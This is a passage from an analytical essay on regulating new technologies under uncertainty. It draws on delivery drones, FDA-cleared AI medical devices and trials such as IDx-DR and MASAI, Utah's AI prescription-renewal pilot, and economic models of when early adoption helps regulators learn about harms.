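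The drone companies have a good point about cost, and a cheap transmitter would ease the disagreement, but one was not yet ready. The FAA had written a standard for a simple beacon, but no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development costs. In tests in 2024, the signal from portable devices weakened depending on where they sat in the cockpit, which way they pointed and how the aircraft was built. In January 2026, the FAA was still asking the public whether any existing device could meet its proposal. Some pilots also don't want to broadcast because they fear the authorities would use the signal to enforce noise rules.

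Earlier trials could have supplied more of the evidence relevant to this dispute, but most waivers rely on ADS-B signals, which aircraft broadcast to report their position. A successful flight under such a waiver shows at most that the drone can avoid aircraft that send these signals, while the dispute is mainly about aircraft that don't.

### What Zipline learned in Rwanda

Evidence can also come from another country. Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, when it could not have run a similar service in the United States. Its drones flew from a base outside the capital and dropped boxes by parachute at the hospitals. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 blood orders that Zipline delivered between 2017 and 2019. Deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, 79 minutes less than the researchers' estimate for driving,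 and the hospitals wasted much less blood.

American regulators could learn a good deal about reliability from that record. A battery that fails in hot weather or a parachute that doesn't open is a problem in any country, and daily flights over several years reveal such faults far better than a demonstration. Zipline also learned how to maintain a fleet and fly it in heavy rain. The company received its North Carolina waiver after more than three years of these flights, though the FAA confined it to two routes for a few months. AOPA reported that by April 2024 Zipline had made more than a million commercial deliveries on four continents.

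Zipline's flights in Rwanda had shown that its drone was dependable, but they were much less useful for judging the risk of collisions with other aircraft. Rwanda has few private planes, while American drones share the sky with many, some of which don't broadcast their position. Zipline still had to show that its drones could avoid these planes, and it developed a system that uses microphones to hear them. In September 2023, the FAA authorized the company to make deliveries around Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, without visual observers.

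The risk to people on the ground didn't carry over well either. Rwanda is densely populated for a mostly rural country, but a drone flying over farms to a hospital lawn is less likely to hit a house or a busy road if it falls than one flying over a suburb to a backyard.

Some of the riskier testing moved abroad. Amazon tested drones in Canada in 2015 while complaining to Congress about the FAA's delays, and made its first customer delivery in England the next year. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to keep companies from shifting their investment overseas.

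"Exporting risk" would be a misleading description of Rwanda's case, though. Its government had chosen the service, and the people exposed to Zipline's early mistakes lived in a country where patients were getting blood faster. A flight that brings blood to a woman hemorrhaging after childbirth justifies more risk than one that brings toothpaste to a house near a pharmacy. The harder ethical question is whether the villagers under the flight paths had any say. Their government's agreement isn't the same as their own, and American customers later benefited from what the company had learned by flying over those villages.

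### Noise in College Station

Amazon started delivering packages by drone in College Station, Texas, in late 2022. In 2024, it asked the FAA for approval to increase its flights from about 200 a day to 469. Residents near the launch site were already complaining about the buzzing, and in July the mayor, John Nichols, wrote to the FAA about it.

The city measured the drones at 47 to 61 decibels, about as loud as conversation. One flight at that volume would bother few people, but 469 flights over fifteen hours would mean a takeoff about every two minutes, plus the return flights. The FAA usually judges aircraft noise by a day-and-night average and treats 65 decibels as significant. That average can stay low even when people living next to the launch site are miserable.

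Some residents also worried about privacy. A delivery drone uses cameras to find its way and check that the ground is clear, so it may record the backyard of someone who hasn't ordered anything. Better evidence about crashes would not reassure that person, but limits on what Amazon can store or share might, as long as someone checks that the company follows them.

Crashes were also a risk. Two of Amazon's newer drones crashed in rain at its test site in Oregon in December 2024, and the company paused deliveries in Texas and Arizona the next month while it changed the software. Crashes were not the main complaint in the mayor's letter, though. More flights would have produced better evidence about how often the drones crash, but they would also have made the noise worse. The neighbors could already hear the drones, so they didn't need a longer trial to find out about the noise.

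Amazon said its newer drone was quieter and told residents it was looking for another site. This is a reasonable way to deal with noise, but it may only move the dispute. DroneLife, the trade publication that McNabb edits, reports that residents of Westborough, Massachusetts, have organized to demand more involvement in Amazon's plans for a drone site, and that the state's transportation department says the company needs state approval.

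The FAA deals with noise through environmental reviews, which it describes on its page *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. But local governments control land use, and a drone company needs somewhere to take off. Opponents can therefore stop a service without winning an argument about safety, much as Culver City might have hampered driverless fleets by blocking their depots.

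### How much public distrust explains

Public distrust seems to explain little of the national delay. The White House has pushed for faster approval since 2025, and the FAA has become much more willing to grant waivers. McNabb reports that it had issued 190 for flights beyond visual line of sight by October 2024. If GAO counted the same way, the FAA issued more than 800 in the next fourteen months, over four times as many as in the previous eight years. All the lead participants in BEYOND told auditors that they were held back by technological problems and the lack of a traffic-management system for drones.

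Ordinary procedure also accounts for part of the wait. The National Academy of Public Administration notes that FAA rulemaking often takes two to three years even when nothing goes wrong. Part 108 has taken about five, and the dispute over right of way is probably one reason.

But the FAA may be underestimating public opposition. Its rulemaking team decided it no longer needed data on the social and economic effects of drones, and the agency stopped collecting data on community engagement. The inspector general warned that without this data, the agency couldn't know how willing communities were to accept BVLOS flights. As companies move from empty countryside to suburbs, disputes like the one in College Station could become a larger obstacle.

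Drones still face a circular problem, but it comes mostly from doubts among regulators and pilots. They want observers because no one has proved that drones can avoid aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and flights with observers can't prove it. Delivery flights without observers would supply the evidence slowly, since a drone may fly for months without meeting such an aircraft. A test site could arrange the encounters instead. A crop-duster pilot with the transmitter off could fly past a drone a hundred times, at a safe difference in height, while engineers recorded how early the drone detected the plane and which way it would have turned.

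## Medical AI: approval with little evidence from use

Because of its doubts about drones, the FAA still requires individual permission for most long flights. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed AI into clinics much faster. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the agency's public list by the end of June 2026, including a record 335 in 2025. Few companies seem to have tested these products in hospitals before selling them. No American law forbids such tests, so a ban can't explain the lack of evidence.

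### How AI devices reach the American market

Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

A new kind of device with low to moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker can apply through the De Novo route. The FDA judges evidence about the device itself and creates a category for it, with conditions that later devices must meet. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective.

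Of the 1,614 authorizations, 1,553 (96%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The De Novo decisions affect more than those 40 devices, because each new device can become a predicate for later ones. Alshahrani found that 22 of them opened categories in which the FDA later cleared another 181 products.

Old records are often enough to show equivalence. Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that finds bleeding in brain scans. A competitor can run its own program on a few hundred stored scans with known diagnoses and show that it does about as well. This costs little and can't hurt a patient. A prospective study needs hospitals to cooperate, could take years, and might produce an embarrassing result.

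Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, describe how financial incentives add to the problem. Investors value a startup largely by whether it has FDA clearance, and insurers that cover cleared devices often don't ask whether patients do better. The company may also have replaced the software by the time a trial ends.

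For some products, the lack of evidence from use hardly matters. About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are imaging machines, such as ultrasound and CT scanners, with AI built in. If the AI only makes a CT image less grainy, engineers can measure the improvement without following patients for years. The lack of evidence is more serious for software that determines which patients a doctor looks at first, or whether a doctor looks at them at all.

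### How many devices have prospective evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues examined the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial, and classed four of those trials as retrospective. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Most trials measured accuracy, and only three had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

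The audit probably missed some trials, because it relied on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries. It lists no trial conducted entirely in one country outside the United States. It should have included MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which is in the same public registry and tested software that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as FDA-approved. But even if the audit missed a hundred trials, about nine in ten devices would still have no trial.

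Earlier audits also found little prospective testing. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reported prospective testing for 33 of 717 radiology devices (5%) authorized by June 2024. A review of 903 devices authorized by August 2024, cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, found that 8% of the studies behind them were prospective and 2% were randomized. The audits used different documents and counted different things, so the newest audit's lower figure doesn't mean testing has become rarer.

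Selling a medical device doesn't automatically produce evidence of how well it works either. People notice when a driverless taxi crashes, and federal rules require a report. But if software misses a tumor, the patient may find out two years later at another hospital, and nobody may trace the late diagnosis to the software. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that regulators have had no central way to track how AI devices perform after approval, and that the FDA has now signed a contract to develop one. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them once they are on sale.

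### IDx-DR: an eye test with no clinician reading the images

The FDA was more demanding with IDx-DR. This software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and decides whether a patient should see an eye specialist. No clinician reads the images first. The software had no predicate, so its maker, IDx, ran a prospective trial, and the FDA advised on the design.

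Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care practices in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye before took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected a picture as too poor, they tried again, and after three failed attempts they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils.

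Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same people. Specialists at a reading center in Wisconsin graded the images without knowing the software's results. An outside firm kept the software locked, so IDx couldn't adjust it or look at the results during the trial.

The researchers could compare the two sets of results for 819 people. The specialists found more than mild disease in 198 of them, and the software caught 173 (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others (90%). After statistical adjustment, the researchers reported a sensitivity (the share of sick people the test catches) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) of 90.7%.

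The paper states that the software exceeded a sensitivity target of 85%. The best estimate was above 85%, but the margin of error runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%.

IDx paid for the trial, and the first author had founded the company. The locked software and outside graders make this less worrying. A more important limit is that the trial measured only accuracy. It didn't track whether patients went to the specialist or kept their sight. It also didn't have ordinary eye doctors examine the same people for comparison, although the paper cites earlier studies in which they caught between 33% and 73% of cases.

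An almost identical version of the software had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, so the share of cases missed was about four times as large in the practices. A study of stored pictures would not have revealed this drop in detection, which Abràmoff and colleagues attribute partly to the novice photographers and partly to the better images that the specialists used to judge the software.

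The FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018. The agency's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a new category, "retinal diagnostic software device". Makers of later devices in this category must supply clinical data on how the devices perform in the conditions where people will use them. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a competing system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

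The FDA cleared a later version of IDx-DR on less evidence. The company replaced the part of the software that judges picture quality, then ran the new version on data from the 2017 trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% for the new version and 87.4% for the old one, according to the FDA file reproduced by Innolitics (2022). Repeating the whole trial for every update would be wasteful, but the replaced part also prompts staff to retake pictures, and tests on stored pictures can't show how staff would respond to different instructions.

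A regulator's caution can lead to more evidence, as the case of IDx-DR shows. The FDA seems to have asked for more evidence because no clinician would check the result, and the company ran a trial it might otherwise have skipped.

### MASAI: a randomized trial of breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or reading with AI support.

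In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. So MASAI compared two ways of organizing screening, both with radiologists making the decisions, rather than testing AI against doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists in the trial's AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual group, and did 44% less reading. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, though, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Doctors call detecting these cancers overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary surgery and radiation.

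The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

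That is a 12% reduction, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and it only just succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". This is true of the women in the trial (82 cases with AI support against 93 without), but chance could easily explain the difference.

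Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference less likely to be due to chance, while specificity was 98.5% in both. However, the higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found this way but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them earlier would be useful. Others may be overdiagnosed. MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so we can't tell from it how many of the extra diagnoses helped.

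The study is still excellent evidence by the standards of medical AI. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for it, and it compared the AI with the screening Swedish women would otherwise have received. The result is most useful for places that also have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the savings would be smaller and the effect on accuracy might differ.

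The software has also changed since MASAI, which tested version 1.7 of Transpara. In a study of stored Norwegian mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but its different scores change which mammograms get a second reader.

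Many Swedish regions had begun using AI in screening by the time the final results came out, according to Lund University. The method had done well in the trial's earlier analyses, and radiologists were in short supply. Distrust evidently did not prevent the trial or the adoption.

### Why good results on stored records can fail in a clinic

A test's results can become much less useful where the disease is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the IDx-DR trial, 73% of the people the software flagged had more than mild disease. Suppose a clinic uses it on 1,000 people, of whom only 100 have disease that severe. At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, it will flag 87 of them along with 84 of the other 900, so about half the referrals will be unnecessary. Developers often test on collections with many cases of disease, because otherwise they would need enormous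 numbers of records. The false alarms may therefore surprise the first clinic to use the software.

Image quality can matter even more. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tried the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital and got a result for only 63% of them. In the American trial, it gave a result for 96% of the people whose images the specialists could grade. The German staff didn't use drops to widen the pupils, and they couldn't retake a picture once the software had rejected it. Almost a quarter of the American participants had needed drops, so this probably explains much of the difference.

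The patients without a result were older, averaging over 60, compared with 46 for those who got one. Staff also had particular trouble photographing people with severe retinopathy, who most needed the test. With practice, a medical student went from 47% unusable pictures on the first day to none on the fourth, but after a break of 196 days the rate was back up to 19%.

*From validation to public health impact* cites a review of 34 real-world studies in which eye-screening AI had a combined sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%, so the German hospital's results don't mean that such software generally fails. But those figures cover only images good enough for the software to grade, and more than a third of the hospital's patients had no such images.

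Software can also behave differently when its input changes. Google tested a mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and it caught more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the team had to reset the score at which the system flags a cancer because the new images differed from the stored ones.

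But a silent trial can't show how doctors will react to the software. Sánchez's review describes experiments in which radiologists became much less accurate when the AI gave them a wrong answer. In another study, doctors who had got used to AI help during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using it. That study compared two periods and wasn't randomized, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

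Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a randomized trial of difficult diagnoses, physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, while those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Testing only the model on stored cases would have badly overestimated how much it helped doctors, at least as they used it then.

Hospitals sometimes discover such problems only after they have bought the software. More than half of American hospitals had adopted a tool from Epic, a medical records company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hardly anyone had measured whether it worked. Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that when independent researchers tested it at one hospital system, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and set off alerts for 18% of all patients admitted.

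### The AI Airlock

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, started a program called the AI Airlock in 2024 to work out how to test medical AI that doesn't fit existing rules well. It selected five products that December. Philips's product drafted the summary at the end of a radiology report, and AutoMedica's used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. The others included Lenus Health's software, which predicted which patients with chronic lung disease would get worse, and a system for monitoring AI after hospitals install it.

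The Airlock didn't give these companies permission to sell anything, and they still had to meet the usual legal requirements. Much of the pilot used simulations, existing data and workshops, with clinicians and other experts judging the software's output. The companies shared their results with the MHRA, which published reports on the pilot in 2025. A second round of seven products followed.

The questions were more basic than whether a product saves lives. For instance, if a model's summary is accurate but leaves out something a radiologist would have mentioned, is that an error? Regulators need an answer before they can decide how large a trial should be or what it should measure.

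The Airlock has attracted little public opposition, probably because little of it involved treating patients. For the same reason, it can't provide much evidence about what happens in a busy clinic. It also covers only a few companies that volunteered, and those with something to hide are unlikely to apply. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, MHRA and FDA officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

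### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah went much further in January 2026, when it announced an agreement that lets the startup Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for patients in the state. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow this. But Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene.

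The software asks patients about their health and their medicines, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed, but not opioids, stimulants for attention disorders or injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy. After that, the plan was to let the software act alone and have doctors check a sample of its renewals afterward.

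If doctors find no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. The first stage can therefore detect a bad system but is too small to show that a good one is safe enough for wide use. The reviewing doctors also see the software's decision first, which might make them more likely to agree with it. The state could test this by having some doctors decide without seeing the software's decision.

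Doctronic has to report data to the state, but how much the public learns depends on what is published. The most useful figures would be how often doctors overruled the software, why, and how many patients had a bad reaction or were hospitalized. Utah would also need the same figures for ordinary renewals, which busy doctors sometimes approve with little review. Before the pilot, the company published a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plans agreed with doctors' plans 99.2% of the time. But those cases involved new complaints, not decisions such as whether to renew a blood pressure drug for someone whose kidneys have started to fail.

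Doctors have objected from the start. The American Medical Association warned that using AI without physicians' input could put patients at risk. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted.

The doctors' concern is reasonable. For some patients, a renewal is the only time in a year when a clinician might notice that the drug no longer suits them. A patient filling in answers on a phone may not mention a new symptom, or may not know it matters. But people who can't get a renewal in time stop taking their medicine, which is also dangerous. Yesil's *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (2026) describes the program as a response to severe shortages of clinicians.

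The pilot started despite the board's distrust because the state's AI policy office had the power to sign the agreement. If the board got its way, Utah would lose some of the only evidence from patients on whether software can prescribe safely. But the board could reasonably reply that a company should first run the software silently alongside doctors in every case, which would answer many of the same questions without letting it prescribe.

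### Patient records and the Royal Free dispute

Distrust is more likely to obstruct medical AI where researchers need people's records. The best-known British dispute began in 2015, when the Royal Free group of London hospitals gave identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warned clinicians when a patient's kidneys were failing. The app used a standard NHS formula rather than AI.

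Patients learned of the arrangement mainly from the press in 2016. The hospitals argued that they could assume consent because the app was part of caring for patients. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, found that the Royal Free had broken the law. Much of the case concerned DeepMind's use of real records to test the app before clinicians relied on it. The commissioner concluded that patients would not have expected this.

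The commissioner required the hospitals to be more open about the work, establish a proper legal basis for any future trials and commission an audit, but didn't fine them or stop the app. The hospitals had never given patients a proper chance to agree or refuse, so the dispute wasn't a case of patients blocking innovation.

People can also withhold their records. In 2021 the government planned to collect patient data from family doctors across England for research and planning. More than a million people opted out of sharing their NHS data in one month, and the government put the plan on hold. By then about 3 million people, roughly one in twenty, had opted out.

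Losing one record in twenty makes little difference to the size of a study. It does more harm if the people who leave differ from those who stay, for instance because they belong to a group that doctors have treated badly, since the software may then work less well for them and nobody will be able to tell. Distrust therefore limits the testing that could build trust, and more openness about who uses the records would probably do more to break this circle than another successful product.

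However, distrust of this kind mostly threatens retrospective studies, and medical AI already has many of those. Google was later able to test its mammography system on more than 100,000 NHS mammograms. Most devices lack prospective evidence, which a larger archive of old records would not supply.

### Enrollment and liability

Reluctance to join a trial seems to be a smaller obstacle. Women learned about the MASAI study when they were invited to screening, and were included unless they opted out. The examination was the same for everyone, so joining required nothing extra of them. The IDx-DR trial required written consent and extra photographs from each participant, yet it enrolled 900 people in about seven months, more than a quarter of them Black.

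Wendler and colleagues (2006) reviewed 20 studies that recorded who agreed to take part in health research and found only small differences between racial and ethnic groups. Minority groups in the United States have good reason to be wary of research after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. Many people assume that this history leads minority groups to avoid research, but researchers may be inviting too few of them rather than meeting too many refusals.

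Trials of AI devices also turn willing people away. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that the trials often excluded pregnant women, people who didn't speak English and people with mental impairments, and almost always excluded children. Some of these exclusions protect patients, but a hospital may later use the device on the same groups without knowing how well it works for them.

Hospitals also worry about who pays if the software is wrong. A doctor might be sued for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults acting as jurors, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that when an AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor less blameworthy for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. Real juries would hear much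 more evidence, but that may not reassure hospitals' lawyers.

It is hard to know how many trials this fear has prevented, because hospitals rarely announce that they have declined to take part. Even a hospital that trusts the software and believes it is better than its doctors may not want to be the first one sued over it. The maker can remove part of this obstacle by accepting the risk itself. IDx-DR's maker does so by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

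## When testing before the risks are known is worth it

A hospital that refuses to try new software for fear of a lawsuit never finds out whether the software would have helped its patients. The refusal may have been wise, but if it was a mistake, nothing happens to correct it. Economists have studied when trying a new technology is worth the risk, and they disagree mainly about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

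### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same pattern in how people and organizations learn. People keep choosing an option they overestimate, so experience corrects the error, but they stop choosing one they underestimate, so that error remains. Learning is therefore biased against risky and novel options, even if nobody involved dislikes risk or change.

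Suppose a system with no defects still has a 5% chance of an incident in each pilot, and a city ends its testing program after one incident. The chance of ten pilots without an incident is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such programs will end within ten pilots.

The records will also make the system look worse than it is. A city that stops after its second pilot has recorded one incident in two pilots, a rate of 50%, and will never run the pilots that would have lowered that rate. If many cities did this, the average of their individual rates would be about 13%. Dividing their total incidents by their total pilots would give about 5%, because the lucky cities ran more pilots and would therefore carry more weight. Cities can correct much of the bias by sharing their records.

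Cities could also be more forgiving, but dangerous systems would then stay in use longer. If each city waited for a second incident before stopping, only 9% of the sound programs would end within ten pilots. But a dangerous system with a 30% chance of an incident in each pilot would get through all ten 15% of the time, compared with 3% if cities stopped after the first incident. Denrell and March warned of this trade-off. Waiting for a second incident may be reasonable if the incidents are blocked streets, but it is much harder to defend if they are deaths.

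The bias can arise even if people only test less after bad results, rather than stopping completely. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner tries something twice, then ten more times if the first results were good but only once more if they were bad. If the true average is zero, the average of the learner's results will be below zero about 59% of the time. Even among people who update their beliefs perfectly, most will end up too pessimistic, though a few very optimistic ones balance them out. Denrell notes that psychologists have used this effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People soon find out if they were wrong to trust a stranger, but not if they were wrong to refuse.

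Distrust is less likely to prevent testing when many people decide separately whether to test. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber stopped testing but Waymo kept driving nearby, so evidence about driverless cars continued to accumulate. But sometimes a distrusted technology really is dangerous, so a regulator needs some way to decide which trials to allow.

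### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back and continue to suffer the damage.

People start with an estimate of the probability of a disaster and lower it the longer none happens. The important assumption is that they learn by waiting, so they lower the estimate at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Since early use doesn't speed up learning, the only reason to start early is to enjoy the benefits sooner, and the reason to hold back is the danger of getting stuck. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add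 others as confidence grows.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years under the best plan, or almost 60 if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. Adoption is slower in the second case because they assume that a more capable technology would also do more damage.

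The 40-year figure is only an illustration. They chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they acknowledge that the right values are very uncertain.

People can learn about some risks by waiting. Researchers can find security flaws in software before anyone deploys it, and a city can watch what happens in neighboring cities. But if Minneapolis had no driverless cars for ten years, the lack of driverless crashes there wouldn't show that the cars were safe. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risks, and they leave the study of experiments in a few sectors for future work.

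The circular argument holds only if people can learn something important from use that they can't learn by waiting. Otherwise, a regulator could refuse every trial and the evidence would still arrive.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumed that regulators learn about AI's harms from its real-world use, and found that this generally favors earlier adoption. He calls the alternative, learning about harms before AI is adopted, "lab learning".

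The model in Gans (2024), an earlier manuscript of the article, has two periods. Using the technology brings a benefit b in each period. With probability m, the technology is harmful and using it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The regulator multiplies second-period benefits and damage by a discount factor D, slightly below 1, because later outcomes count for a little less. It can withdraw the technology after the first period.

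If the regulator learned nothing from use, each period would bring b − md on average, so using the technology would be worthwhile only if m were below b/d.

Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. The first period still brings b − md on average. In the second, the regulator keeps the technology if it is harmless, which has probability 1 − m, and gains b. If it is harmful, the regulator withdraws it and gains nothing. The expected total is

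b − md + D(1 − m)b

Collecting the terms that contain m gives (1 + D)b − m(d + Db), which is above zero when

m < (1 + D)b / (d + Db)

If b = 1, d = 4 and D = 0.9, then without learning the regulator should allow the technology only if m is below 0.25. With learning, the threshold rises to about 0.39. If m is 0.3, for example, allowing the technology loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but the chance to keep it in the second if it is harmless is worth 0.63, so the expected total is 0.43.

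(The manuscript prints the denominator as d − Db, which would put the threshold at 0.61. This contradicts its own expression for the total. With m at 0.6, the total would be −1.04, a heavy loss.)

With these numbers, a regulator who puts the probability of harm above 0.39 should not allow the technology at all, even though the regulator will then never learn whether that was right. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in the journal Economic Policy, is therefore too strong when it sums up Gans's argument as leaving "no reason to delay" if only real use can reveal the harms.

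### How a small trial can beat full use

Gans assumed that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of full use. If a technology were harmful, a pilot at 1% of full use would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. This makes small pilots look pointless. When m is 0.3, a pilot covering less than 22% of full use couldn't bring m below 0.25 even if it found no harm, so the regulator would refuse the technology whatever the pilot found. When use is reversible, the best choice in the model is therefore either full use or none.

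Real pilots can do much better. Fifty driverless cars are a tiny part of a city's traffic, but a year of their driving would probably be enough to show if they injured people at twice the rate of human drivers.

Suppose a pilot at 1% of full use had a 90% chance of revealing the harm if there was one. With the same numbers as before, the pilot would be worth about 0.55, compared with 0.43 for full use, because it puts far fewer people at risk in the first period. It remains the better choice as long as its chance of revealing the harm is above about 76%. A small pilot of driverless vehicles would have a far lower chance of revealing a harm measured in deaths. The case for learning by doing is therefore often a case for a well-designed trial. It supports rapid deployment only when the harm is too rare or too dependent on scale for a trial to find.

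Outside the model, Gans also argued in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) for more small-scale experiments, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also put testing before release. Their regulator chooses whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox. If it tests the algorithm, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that a tax on expected harm wouldn't work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

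### When people can't stop using the technology

Learning by doing is less attractive if early use is hard to reverse. Suppose people must keep in the second period whatever share of the technology they adopted in the first, even if it proves harmful. Early use still reveals the harm, but it also makes some of it permanent.

With the same b, d and D, full use from the start is now worthwhile only if m is below about 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.29, the best choice is to start with partial use. At 0.25, for instance, the regulator should start at half of full use and expand only if no harm appears. Above 0.29, it should not start. (These figures come from Gans's expression for the total payoff, which some of the manuscript's printed formulas for this case don't match.)

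The table gives the probability of harm below which full use from the start is worthwhile. The figures for learning by waiting are based on a 50% chance that one period of research will reveal that a harmful technology is harmful.

| How people learn about the harm | Use can be stopped | Use can't be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| By waiting | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| By doing | 0.39 | 0.15 (partial use up to 0.29) |

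Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than their conclusions suggest. When people can't stop using a technology, both approaches make an optimistic regulator more cautious. They differ most when people can stop and only real use will reveal the harm. A driverless-taxi pilot fits that description fairly well, since a city can order the cars off the road. Acemoglu and Lensman give the use of language models in secondary schools as an example of something hard to reverse.

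### Caps and speed limits

In these models the regulator controls how much people use the technology. In practice a company usually makes that choice, knows more than the regulator, and has more to gain from going ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the rule that best protects the public in the worst case when the regulator can't tell what, if anything, the company will learn. The rule they found is simple. The company pays a fixed fee to take part, then experiments without further taxes until it reaches a hard quota and has to stop.

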